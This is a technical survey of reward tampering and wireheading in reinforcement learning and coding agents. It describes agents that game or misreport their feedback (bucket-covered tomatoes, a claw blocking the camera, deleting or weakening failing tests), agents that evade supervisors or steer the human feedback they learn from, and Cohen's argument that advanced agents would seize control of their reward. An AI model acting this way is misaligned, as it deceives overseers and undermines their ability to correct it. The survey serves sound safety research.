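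Each time the prediction-seeking agent predicts wrongly, it rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Identifying a complex world can take many errors. The agent needs fewer to learn that it has a box, because many possible worlds contain one. It then programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, in effect building its own dark room, and makes no more errors.

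The knowledge-seeking agent scores higher when its observations rule out more possible worlds. Observations that it makes up with the box would be the same in every world that contains a box, so they cannot rule out any of those worlds in favor of another. To rule out more of them, the agent has to let real observations through.

The reward-seeking agent can change the reward value and leave the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace the observations themselves, so they suppress far more data about the world.

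The argument assumes that the agents consider every computable world, which no real computer could do, and that they have already explored enough to be as sure as necessary that the box exists. The box runs any program they send, and the outside world cannot interfere with that program. In this part of the argument, nothing can harm the agents while they use the box. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" here instead of theorems.

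Their case for the knowledge-seeking agent is narrower than the others. They conclude only that a version that already knows how the world will respond to its actions will not consistently use the box. They expect an agent that still has to learn about the world to behave similarly. Their possible worlds are also deterministic programs, so the model leaves out the pure randomness that can keep a novelty-seeking agent watching a noisy television.

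Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent avoids the delusion box, which would let it alter its own observations, because its only objective is to learn about the world. This is of limited help to designers who want an agent to do something else, such as clean a floor.

### True and observed reward

A much simpler agent can also receive a misleading reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. Their model covers bugs and badly specified rewards as well as deliberate tampering.

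In the model, every state *s* of the world has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function *C* connects them:

observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(true reward in *s*)

*C* outputs the true reward in a state with a working sensor, but in the shower it outputs 1 whatever the true reward is. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew everything about the world from the start.

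"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) proves that if the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, a house robot might observe the maximum reward when it stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. It might suspect that reward and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking could be the corrupt one, and the robot couldn't tell from its data which to trust.

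Limiting the corruption does not by itself prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues next assumed that only a few states were corrupt, that many others offered high true rewards, and that the agent could move around freely. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In the worst case, both had an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states. With 100 states, each would lose 0.99 out of a possible 1.

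The second approach also fails, because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent cannot use information from other states to detect the error.

Richer feedback can contradict a corrupt reward signal. The robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn about one state while in another. If at most two states give corrupt reports, reports from five states are enough to establish a given state's reward, since at least three of them must be right. A single report from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, would also be enough. Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that pursues true reward falls to zero over time.

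The guarantee depends on the limit on corrupt states. If every state were corrupt in a consistent way, all the reports would agree but could be wrong. An agent could cause this by carrying a delusion box everywhere.

When better feedback is unavailable, designers can limit how hard the agent optimises. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a cut-off. If good states are plentiful and 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.36 when 4 percent of states are corrupt.

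Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, while one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which chooses better-looking actions more often | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, with a cut-off of 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

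Q-learning and the quantilising agent had almost the same observed reward, so observed reward alone would not have revealed the failure. The quantilising agent's true reward varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32, because its random choice can still land on the corrupt tile.

### Tomatoes under a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which an agent can alter its own observations. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that appear watered. When the agent stands on one particular square, a bucket covers its head and makes every tomato look watered. The researchers also kept a hidden score of how many tomatoes were actually watered.

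Suppose there are ten tomatoes, all watered at the start, and the agent goes straight under the bucket and stays there for 100 steps. It observes ten watered tomatoes at every step. In fact, about half are dry after 23 steps, and on average fewer than one is still watered at the end.

| What the agent does for 100 steps | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps eight of the ten tomatoes watered on average | 800 | 800 |
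| Stays under the bucket | 1,000 | About 310 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to get a high observed reward by altering their observations but did badly on the hidden score.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the true reward earned in a version of the game where the misleading square is a sprinkler. A reasonable starting policy earned 5.86. Training on the observed reward lowered this to 2.35, while training on the true reward raised it to 8.54.

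Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair. An agent that has only the observed reward cannot tell whether the bucket is a trick or a device that waters every plant at once. This is a simple case of the impossibility result, and any remedy needs further information.

*Correlated Proxies* gets that information from the starting policy, which rarely visits the misleading square. The method penalises an agent for spending time in situations that are unusual under that policy. With the best version of this penalty, true reward rose to 9.17. Penalising unusual actions instead raised it only to 6.24, probably because a few unusual moves are enough to reach the square and stay there. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers may struggle to find if they cannot measure true reward.

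*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a program that protects the agent by rejecting some of its data. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it, then scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience. A copy trained on an experience under the bucket neglects the tomatoes and scores lower, so the program discards that experience.

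On the tomato game and six other tasks, the protected agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the researchers first trained the tomato agent in a garden without a bucket, and scored its copies using a model of the garden whose estimates the bucket could not distort. They also proved that the filter never rejects an experience that would improve true performance by more than twice the maximum error in its estimates. If those estimates are poor, the filter could discard data that would correct them.

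### Rewards that the agent can reset

Two experiments from November 2026 let agents alter an internal reward directly. Both used DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent needs a key to open a door. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), the agents also earned a limited reward for relieving simulated needs, and could take an action that tampered with that signal. Agents in all 80 runs took that action. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

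The agents' internal reward averaged 0.71 to 0.74 per episode, close to its cap of 0.75. The cap did not prevent tampering, just as it would not stop a cleaning robot from blocking its camera. The agents' frequent tampering is weaker evidence than the unopened doors, because an agent acting at random would take the tampering action about 91 times in a 640-step episode.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared agents with and without an action that reset their internal reward signal. All 20 runs solved the task without the action, but only 4 of 20 did with it. The average internal reward was nevertheless higher with the action (0.637 versus 0.592, out of a maximum of 0.640), so someone watching only that reward would have seen a slight improvement.

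### A claw in front of the camera

An agent can also block the view of a human evaluator. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which OpenAI researchers wanted to train a robot claw to grasp objects without writing a reward function by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the claw came closer to doing the task. The program inferred a reward from these choices and trained the robot to increase it.

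The person evaluating the robot saw the scene from only one angle. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it was not. This hid the gap between the claw and the object, evidence that would have lowered the robot's score.

Clips in which the claw hid the object looked like successful grasps, so the person preferred them, and training made that position more common. The robot could learn this without any idea of what the person could see. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the person's judgement was the observed reward, and the true reward depended on whether the robot had grasped the object.

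The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, so a claw hovering in front of the object no longer looked as though it was holding it. The way people compared clips did not have to change. The cues addressed this particular trick, but a robot might still find another position that looks better than it is.

An agent can also exploit a gap in the evaluator's view that it did not create. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, which avoided the penalty just as blocking the supervisor's view would have.

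### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Agents can also fabricate welcome data instead of hiding unwelcome data. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent trained to play the dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and it earned 50 points when the software detected the Oracle nearby. It also received a reward based on a language model's judgements about which game messages showed progress.

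The agent completed the task in about 30 percent of attempts, yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold, which gave other monsters random appearances. It then approached a monster without attacking and tried to survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software checked only the monster's appearance, so it recorded a success.

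The NetHack agent's behavior is close to what Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does with its box, since both agents produce the observation that counts as success. The NetHack agent hid nothing, though. The word "Hallu" appeared at the bottom of the screen while it was hallucinating, but the success check did not use it.

The tomato agent's bucket both hides the dry plants and shows watered ones in their place. The fix was simpler in NetHack, where the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

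An agent trained only on the task's own reward did not find the trick. The language model's reward seems to have helped by teaching the agent to survive long enough to find it. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without much changing their meaning, the agent instead learned to go down into the dungeon and look for the Oracle.

Dharna and colleagues also report manufactured evidence in a system called ACES. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the writer started adding comments that described its simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the labeller copied those descriptions. The researchers solved this by showing the labeller only the code, whereas the claw's evaluators had needed more information.

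### Whether advanced agents would take over their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to find its own way of interfering, even if nobody provided a bucket or a tampering action. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument starting from an imagined magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly shows how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent, which has to learn what makes the number go up.

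Two explanations fit everything the agent has observed so far. Its reward may depend on the number on the box, or on the number in the camera's image. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a card marked 1 in front of the camera. Under the first explanation, the reward should be 0.4, and under the second it should be 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the explanation the agent's designers intended. No test can refute the second explanation, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

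An agent that plans to maximise its reward would then try to take and keep control of the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the most alarming version of this conclusion, in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

Ring and Orseau found a related incentive when they allowed the outside world to change an agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The box guarantees the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only if it loses the code that operates the box.

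The argument depends on the agent learning its goal from what it observes, planning far ahead, and being at least as good as people at thinking of explanations. The agent must not start with a strong bias towards the intended explanation, and testing the alternatives must take few resources. The alarming conclusion also requires that the agent can gain control of its reward and defeat people who try to stop it.

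Hear This Idea includes among the challenges to Cohen's view the objection that training with rewards may not produce an agent that aims at reward. Many methods use the reward only to adjust the agent's network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. If the agent never tampered during training, these adjustments never reinforced tampering, and the agent may keep doing what worked.

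The objection is strongest for agents that repeat rewarded behaviour without predicting its consequences. It is weaker for agents that learn to predict reward and use those predictions to choose plans, which are much closer to the ones Cohen and colleagues analyse. The DoorKey agents did not need this foresight because they could easily find the tampering action by chance.

Another objection is that agents can tamper with their rewards without causing a catastrophe. When the DoorKey agents did so, the only harm was that they failed to open the door. An agent would have a reason to gather resources and resist people only if it planned over a long period and expected someone to interfere. It would also need the ability to succeed, which the small-grid experiments do not test.

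Designers might also give the agent reasons to favour the intended explanation. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent built to pursue true reward can learn it by comparing enough independent reports, if it knows that only a limited number of states can be corrupt. Cohen and colleagues, who do not assume this limit, argue that their idealised agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. For a very capable agent, the dispute is therefore about whether designers could enforce such a limit on every source of feedback it can reach.

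Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, but raise concerns about them. A myopic agent, which considers only rewards in the near future, has little reason to work towards a long takeover. An agent that imitates people does not have to maximise reward. Cohen describes the appeal of reinforcement learning as pursuing long-term goals without just copying a human, and both designs give up part of that. A risk-averse agent might avoid untested interventions, and a quantilising agent would not always choose the plan with the highest expected reward.

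Everitt and colleagues also consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the goal from people's behaviour instead of receiving a reward. The agent still relies on its sensors to observe that behaviour. In their example, the agent misperceives a person's actions whenever it is in one particular state, wrongly infers that the person prefers that state, and stays there.

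## Agents that steer the feedback from which they learn their goal

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to influence what they tell it, even if its sensors work perfectly. In value learning, the agent starts out unsure which of several reward functions is right and learns from people's answers, choices or corrections while it acts.

Suppose an agent has two possible goals, each equally likely to be the right one. Pursuing the first earns 10 if it is right, pursuing the second earns 1 if it is right, and pursuing the wrong goal earns nothing. If the agent asks a person a neutral question about which goal is right and follows the answer, it expects to earn (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. If it can word the question so that the person always names the first goal, and it treats the answer as final, it expects to earn 10. But the leading question does not change what the person wants, so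 the agent earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5.

The agent may also prefer not to ask. Suppose it can predict that the person will name the second goal, but only an actual answer can change its goal. Asking would leave it with a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, the first goal keeps its weight of one half, and pursuing it has an expected score of 5. The agent therefore suppresses the unwelcome answer by never asking for it.

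### Dewey's proposal and the "cake or death" problem

Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning agents aim to maximise expected reward, and that this aim does not match human goals. In his alternative, as the blog post *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent has several possible utility functions (rules for scoring outcomes) and assigns a probability to each. It scores each possible future using the probabilities it would assign if that future came about.

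Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Cake, or death!* writes the rule as a formula. Given evidence *e*, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ_*w* P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × Σ_*u* *u*(*w*) P(*C*(*u*) | *w*)

where *w* is a possible world, *u*(*w*) is the score that utility function *u* gives it, and *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct one.

In Armstrong's example, an agent gives equal probability to two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if producing it is the correct goal. The agent can first ask its programmer, without losing points, which goal is correct.

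In the naive version of the problem, the designer replaces P(*C*(*u*) | *w*) with the agent's probabilities from before it hears the answer, so the agent judges its later actions by its present values. It values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. The programmer is equally likely to say "cake" or "death", so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With the original formula, the agent values the cake at 1 if the programmer says "cake" and the deaths at 3 if the programmer says "death". Asking is then worth 2 on average, so the agent asks.

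The original formula still fails if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because only the spoken answer changes the agent's values. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, the agent would prefer to ask. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent can choose whom to ask from 100 people who would say "cake" and one who would say "death". Deaths are easier to produce in this model, so an agent with the same flaw would have a reason to ask the one person who would say "death".

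Armstrong's remedy was to require that no action change the expected probability of any utility function:

E[P(*C*(*u*)) | *a*] = P(*C*(*u*))

The agent can still learn. An answer may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both outcomes equally likely beforehand. If it can predict the answer, it must already have the values that the answer would give it.

Armstrong (2015) showed in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that this condition is not strict enough. Suppose the agent can produce either three of one thing (cake or death) or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5 by producing three of the easier thing. If a reliable source tells it that the harder option is the moral one, its expected score falls to 1, which gives it a reason to avoid hearing this. Yet cake and death remain equally likely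 to be right, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He did not know how to build such an agent and thought the stricter condition might be too strong to be useful.

A reader of the blog post suggested defining a world by what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. The programmer's answer would then be a fact about the world even if the agent never asked for it. Later theory uses a similar idea.

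### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave precise definitions. The agent follows a policy *π* in an unknown environment *μ*, and its prior *ξ* gives each possible environment a starting probability. A complete history *h* lists everything the agent has done and observed by the end. A learning process *ρ* assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions *R* after each complete history. Their weighted average is

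*e*(*h*) = Σ_*R* P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) *R*

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected value of this average. For every partial history *h*ₘ, the sum

Σ_*h* P(*h* | *h*ₘ, *π*, *ξ*) *e*(*h*)

must be the same for every policy *π*. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can push its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment alone must determine the probabilities of the reward functions, through some rule *η*, and the agent must learn its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

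P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = Σ_*μ* P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*)

One example is a child who asks one parent which career to choose and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor goal. How this learning process is classified depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Class | Effect of choosing a parent |
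|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None, because both reveal the same fact |
| "Banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Settles the goal when they disagree, but does not change the odds |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable | Lets the child pick the goal |

In the second case, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A rule based only on the environment would have to assign probability 1 to the banker goal to match the mother's answer, and probability 1 to the doctor goal to match the father's. It cannot do both, so the process is influenceable.

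The simplest theorem is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To prove it, substitute the second definition into the sum in the first. The sum then contains the agent's average future probability for each environment. For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, this equals its present probability, P(*μ* | *h*ₘ, *ξ*), whatever policy it follows. The sum becomes

Σ_*μ* P(*μ* | *h*ₘ, *ξ*) Σ_*R* P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) *R*

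which does not contain *π*.

An unriggable process can still reward bad behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a coin toss that decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that makes it earn the reward if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the rewarded outcome is still equally likely to be a win for white or for black. The agent takes the action because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

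Their main theorem is a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The counterpart may need a larger set of environments, but the agent's predictions stay the same. This equivalence does not make the original process safe, because the counterpart may use reward functions that nobody proposed. For example, when both parents in the second case say "banker", the counterpart's reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

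### A policy that is worse under every goal

Armstrong and colleagues then change the riggable case by taking 1 point from the child for asking the mother, whichever goal is right.

| Whom the child asks | Reward under the banker goal | Reward under the doctor goal | Goal the child learns | Score the child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

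Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother under either goal. The child still asks the mother, because asking her scores 9 under the goal she names, while asking the father scores only 1 under the goal he names. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

If a learning process is unriggable, its best policy is provably never one that another policy is certain to beat under every candidate goal. Suppose there were such a better policy. For each goal, choose a threshold between the better policy's worst result and the worse policy's best result. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average goal, and the thresholds can be chosen so that their average is also the same for both. The better policy scores above that average and the worse one scores below it, so the worse one cannot be the best policy.

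They prove that, for any riggable process, designers could replace the candidate reward functions with others that make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. At some point, two actions must lead to different average goals. The replacement makes one action score 1 point less than the other under every goal, but also makes it lead to a goal with higher rewards. The agent then scores 1 by taking the worse action and 0 by taking the other. The theorem does not show that every riggable process sacrifices reward with the goals its designers chose.

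### Learning about a fixed fact

Designers can avoid rigging by treating the right goal as a fixed fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. In the opening example, an agent with an accurate model of people predicts that the leading question will get the same answer whichever goal is right. That answer provides no evidence about the goal, so asking the leading question is worth 5, compared with 5.5 for the neutral one.

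In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this direct learning and illustrate it with an agent that is initially rewarded for gathering rocks, though its user wants diamonds. The user corrects the reward if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the reward settings. An ordinary agent changes them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then gathers both. An agent that evaluates future outcomes by its current reward, and foresees the correction, avoids the user and gathers rocks, which repeats the naive cake-or-death error. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible.

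Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, a direct learner would want to influence feedback only to make it more informative. The assumptions are that the feedback affects the world only through the agent, reveals nothing else about how the world works, and is not itself a source of reward. Even then, the agent might interrogate people forcefully to learn what they want.

The main drawback is that designers have to specify how feedback depends on the right goal. The agent cannot learn this from data because it never observes the right goal. A common model assumes that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but it does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. If the agent's model treats every answer as sincere, the agent has no reason to prefer a leading question, but it will wrongly become certain if it happens to ask one.

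Later researchers have studied this approach through assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows. Earlier work used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant may still have reasons to restrict what the person sees. It might do so to communicate what it knows, to learn the person's preferences from what they then choose, or because the person makes irrational decisions. The second reason no longer applies if the person plays optimally or can state their preferences directly.

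The right goal may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes feedback based on a person's current preferences from feedback based on preferences that the agent's actions do not affect. Only the second kind gives the agent a fixed fact to learn. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person may have a different preference in each round, and the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning the best assistance in one version of this problem.

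### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare three versions of an instruction to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If the reward is the one written there an hour ago, the agent cannot change it. If it is the one written there an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. If it is the one people would have written an hour from now had they never turned the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

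For a default policy *π*₀, each environment determines the probabilities of the reward functions by

P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) = Σ_*h* P(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) P(*R* | *h*, *ρ*)

The agent's actual policy does not appear in this formula.

They tested this in a small grid where the agent could collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor, with a penalty of 0.1 for each move. The default policy was to ask the mother, so they treated her answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, which pursued the goal she would have named.

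| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its estimated reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

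In the first row, the ordinary agent loses 0.4 by walking over to get an answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids an answer it can predict, even though both parents would give the same answer. The third comparison depends on the researchers' decision to trust the mother, since the father is equally likely to say "banker".

The method needs a suitable default policy, but the agent does not have to follow it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine a concert robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults and later earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Half of the visitors are adults, and people look their age two-thirds of the time. Human staff check 1 percent of visitors, correct any wrong wristbands and penalise the robot by 1 point for each. The robot's expected score is about 0.50 points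 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead base the drinks reward on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity. This depends only on the visitor's age, so extra wristbands no longer help. The robot can use this default without actually checking everyone, which would annoy visitors and earn it an expected score of −1.

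The agent also has to predict what would have happened under the default. Everitt and colleagues note that it can learn this if people's feedback works the same way in the actual and imagined situations, so designers don't have to specify how feedback depends on the right goal. The method can take a lot of computation, and it limits people's control because a correction they make now may differ from what they would have said under the default. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

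### Paying an agent not to care

Indifference methods let people change an agent's goal without giving it a reason to resist or encourage the change. In Armstrong's 2015 version, when people replace utility function *u* with *v*, the agent's score becomes

*v* − E(*v* | change) + E(*u* | no change)

Suppose the agent expects 10 from its old goal, *u*, and 1 from its new goal, *v*. Its expected score after the change is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, the same as if its goal had not changed. If it expected 100 from *v*, its expected score would still be 10. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues *u* as usual before the change and *v* afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

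An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the system that lets people correct it. Armstrong points out that such an agent might dismantle an off switch if it needed the parts. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present goal. The formula requires the agent's possible scores to be limited, and it gives the agent no particular incentive to learn better values. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction to its reward, so the arrangement may not last.

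Everitt and colleagues describe a related method in which the agent judges plans by its current reward function and ignores the possibility that this function will change. In the diamond example, this agent does not avoid the user or alter the settings, and it gathers diamonds once corrected. But since it does not plan for a change of goal, it may take less care to keep other options open. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that designers can always make an agent indifferent by deleting every goal from its planning model, but that this also disconnects the agent's actions from the reward, so the hard part is keeping the agent useful.

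### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action people judge. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval score. This extends the idea of decoupled feedback, in which an agent can ask about situations other than its current one, as when a robot standing in the kitchen asks about the shower.

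For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to do useful work, which has a true approval of 1, or press a button, which has a true approval of 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to any feedback given at that step. If people judge the action the agent takes, work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10. With decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action people are judging, which adds an average of 5 to both scores. Work then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the true difference of 1 remains.

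Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a training method that makes actions with better feedback more likely. Let *δ* be the true approval of the judged action *k*, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. The average training step is

E[(*δ* + *c*) ∇log *π*(*k*)] = E[*δ* ∇log *π*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log *π*(*k*)]

where ∇log *π*(*k*) is the direction that makes *k* more likely. The second term separates in this way because the agent draws the two actions independently. It equals zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The average step is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

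Researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving them. They recorded tampering whenever the true and observed feedback differed by more than a set amount.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
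| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval without planning ahead. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then cut tampering by about half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients. The detector worked on an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had learned to move the blocks a little at a time tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

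The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment did not test whether people could judge actions accurately. People may find it harder to judge actions the agent has not taken. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than human supervisors could judge one by one.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. A leading question can break this assumption by raising approval for actions that serve one goal and lowering it for others. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if taking it increases the feedback on that same action, as flattery would if it made people approve of flattery. They suspect that decoupled approval might still work if agents rarely choose such actions, but they have not proved it.

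## Coding agents that remove or bypass failing tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. Much of its feedback comes from automated tests, which it can often edit. A coding agent can read a test and work out what would make it pass, whereas GenProg's variants deleted their answer files through random changes.

### Training on code that must pass tests

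Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, software runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. The coded objective is to pass the tests, but developers want software that works. NDTV points out that if a model cheats convincingly enough, it gets the reward anyway and training reinforces the cheating.

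A failing test is unwelcome data because it lowers the score. Suppose a program passes nine of its ten tests. If a coding agent deletes the failing test, the pass rate rises from 90 to 100 percent, and if the reward depends on passing every test, it rises from 0 to 1. The program is no better, and its developers have lost the one test that showed what was wrong with it.

Training can favour deleting a failing test even when honest attempts produce more passes in total. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task. In 95 it tries to fix the program, and 10 of these pass. In the other five it deletes the failing test, and all five pass. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the task, which is 0.15 here. Each pass then reinforces what the model did with a strength of 0.85, and each failure discourages it with a strength of 0.15.

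| What the model does | Attempts | Total push if deletion works | Total push if the evaluator restores the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the program | 95 | −4.25 | +0.5 |
| Deletes the failing test | 5 | +4.25 | −0.5 |

Restoring the original tests before scoring makes training discourage deleting tests instead of encouraging it. The push towards deletion is also weaker on easier tasks. If 76 of the 95 honest attempts passed, it would be only 0.95, because a pass would be closer to the average score.

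A model cannot learn a shortcut through reinforcement learning unless it sometimes tries it, and what it learns on one problem may not carry over to the next. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise reward hacking across problems. The GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily in fine-tuning experiments, where a model learns from worked examples.

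### Ways past a failing test

The simplest kind of tampering is to delete a test or mark it to be skipped, so that it never runs. An agent can also weaken a test by changing the expected answer or removing an assertion, the line that states what must be true. The test still runs and appears in the count, but it no longer checks for the fault. The program can also end the run early and report success before the failing test runs. This works only if the evaluator relies on the program's exit status, as most of the libtiff test scripts in the GenProg study did.

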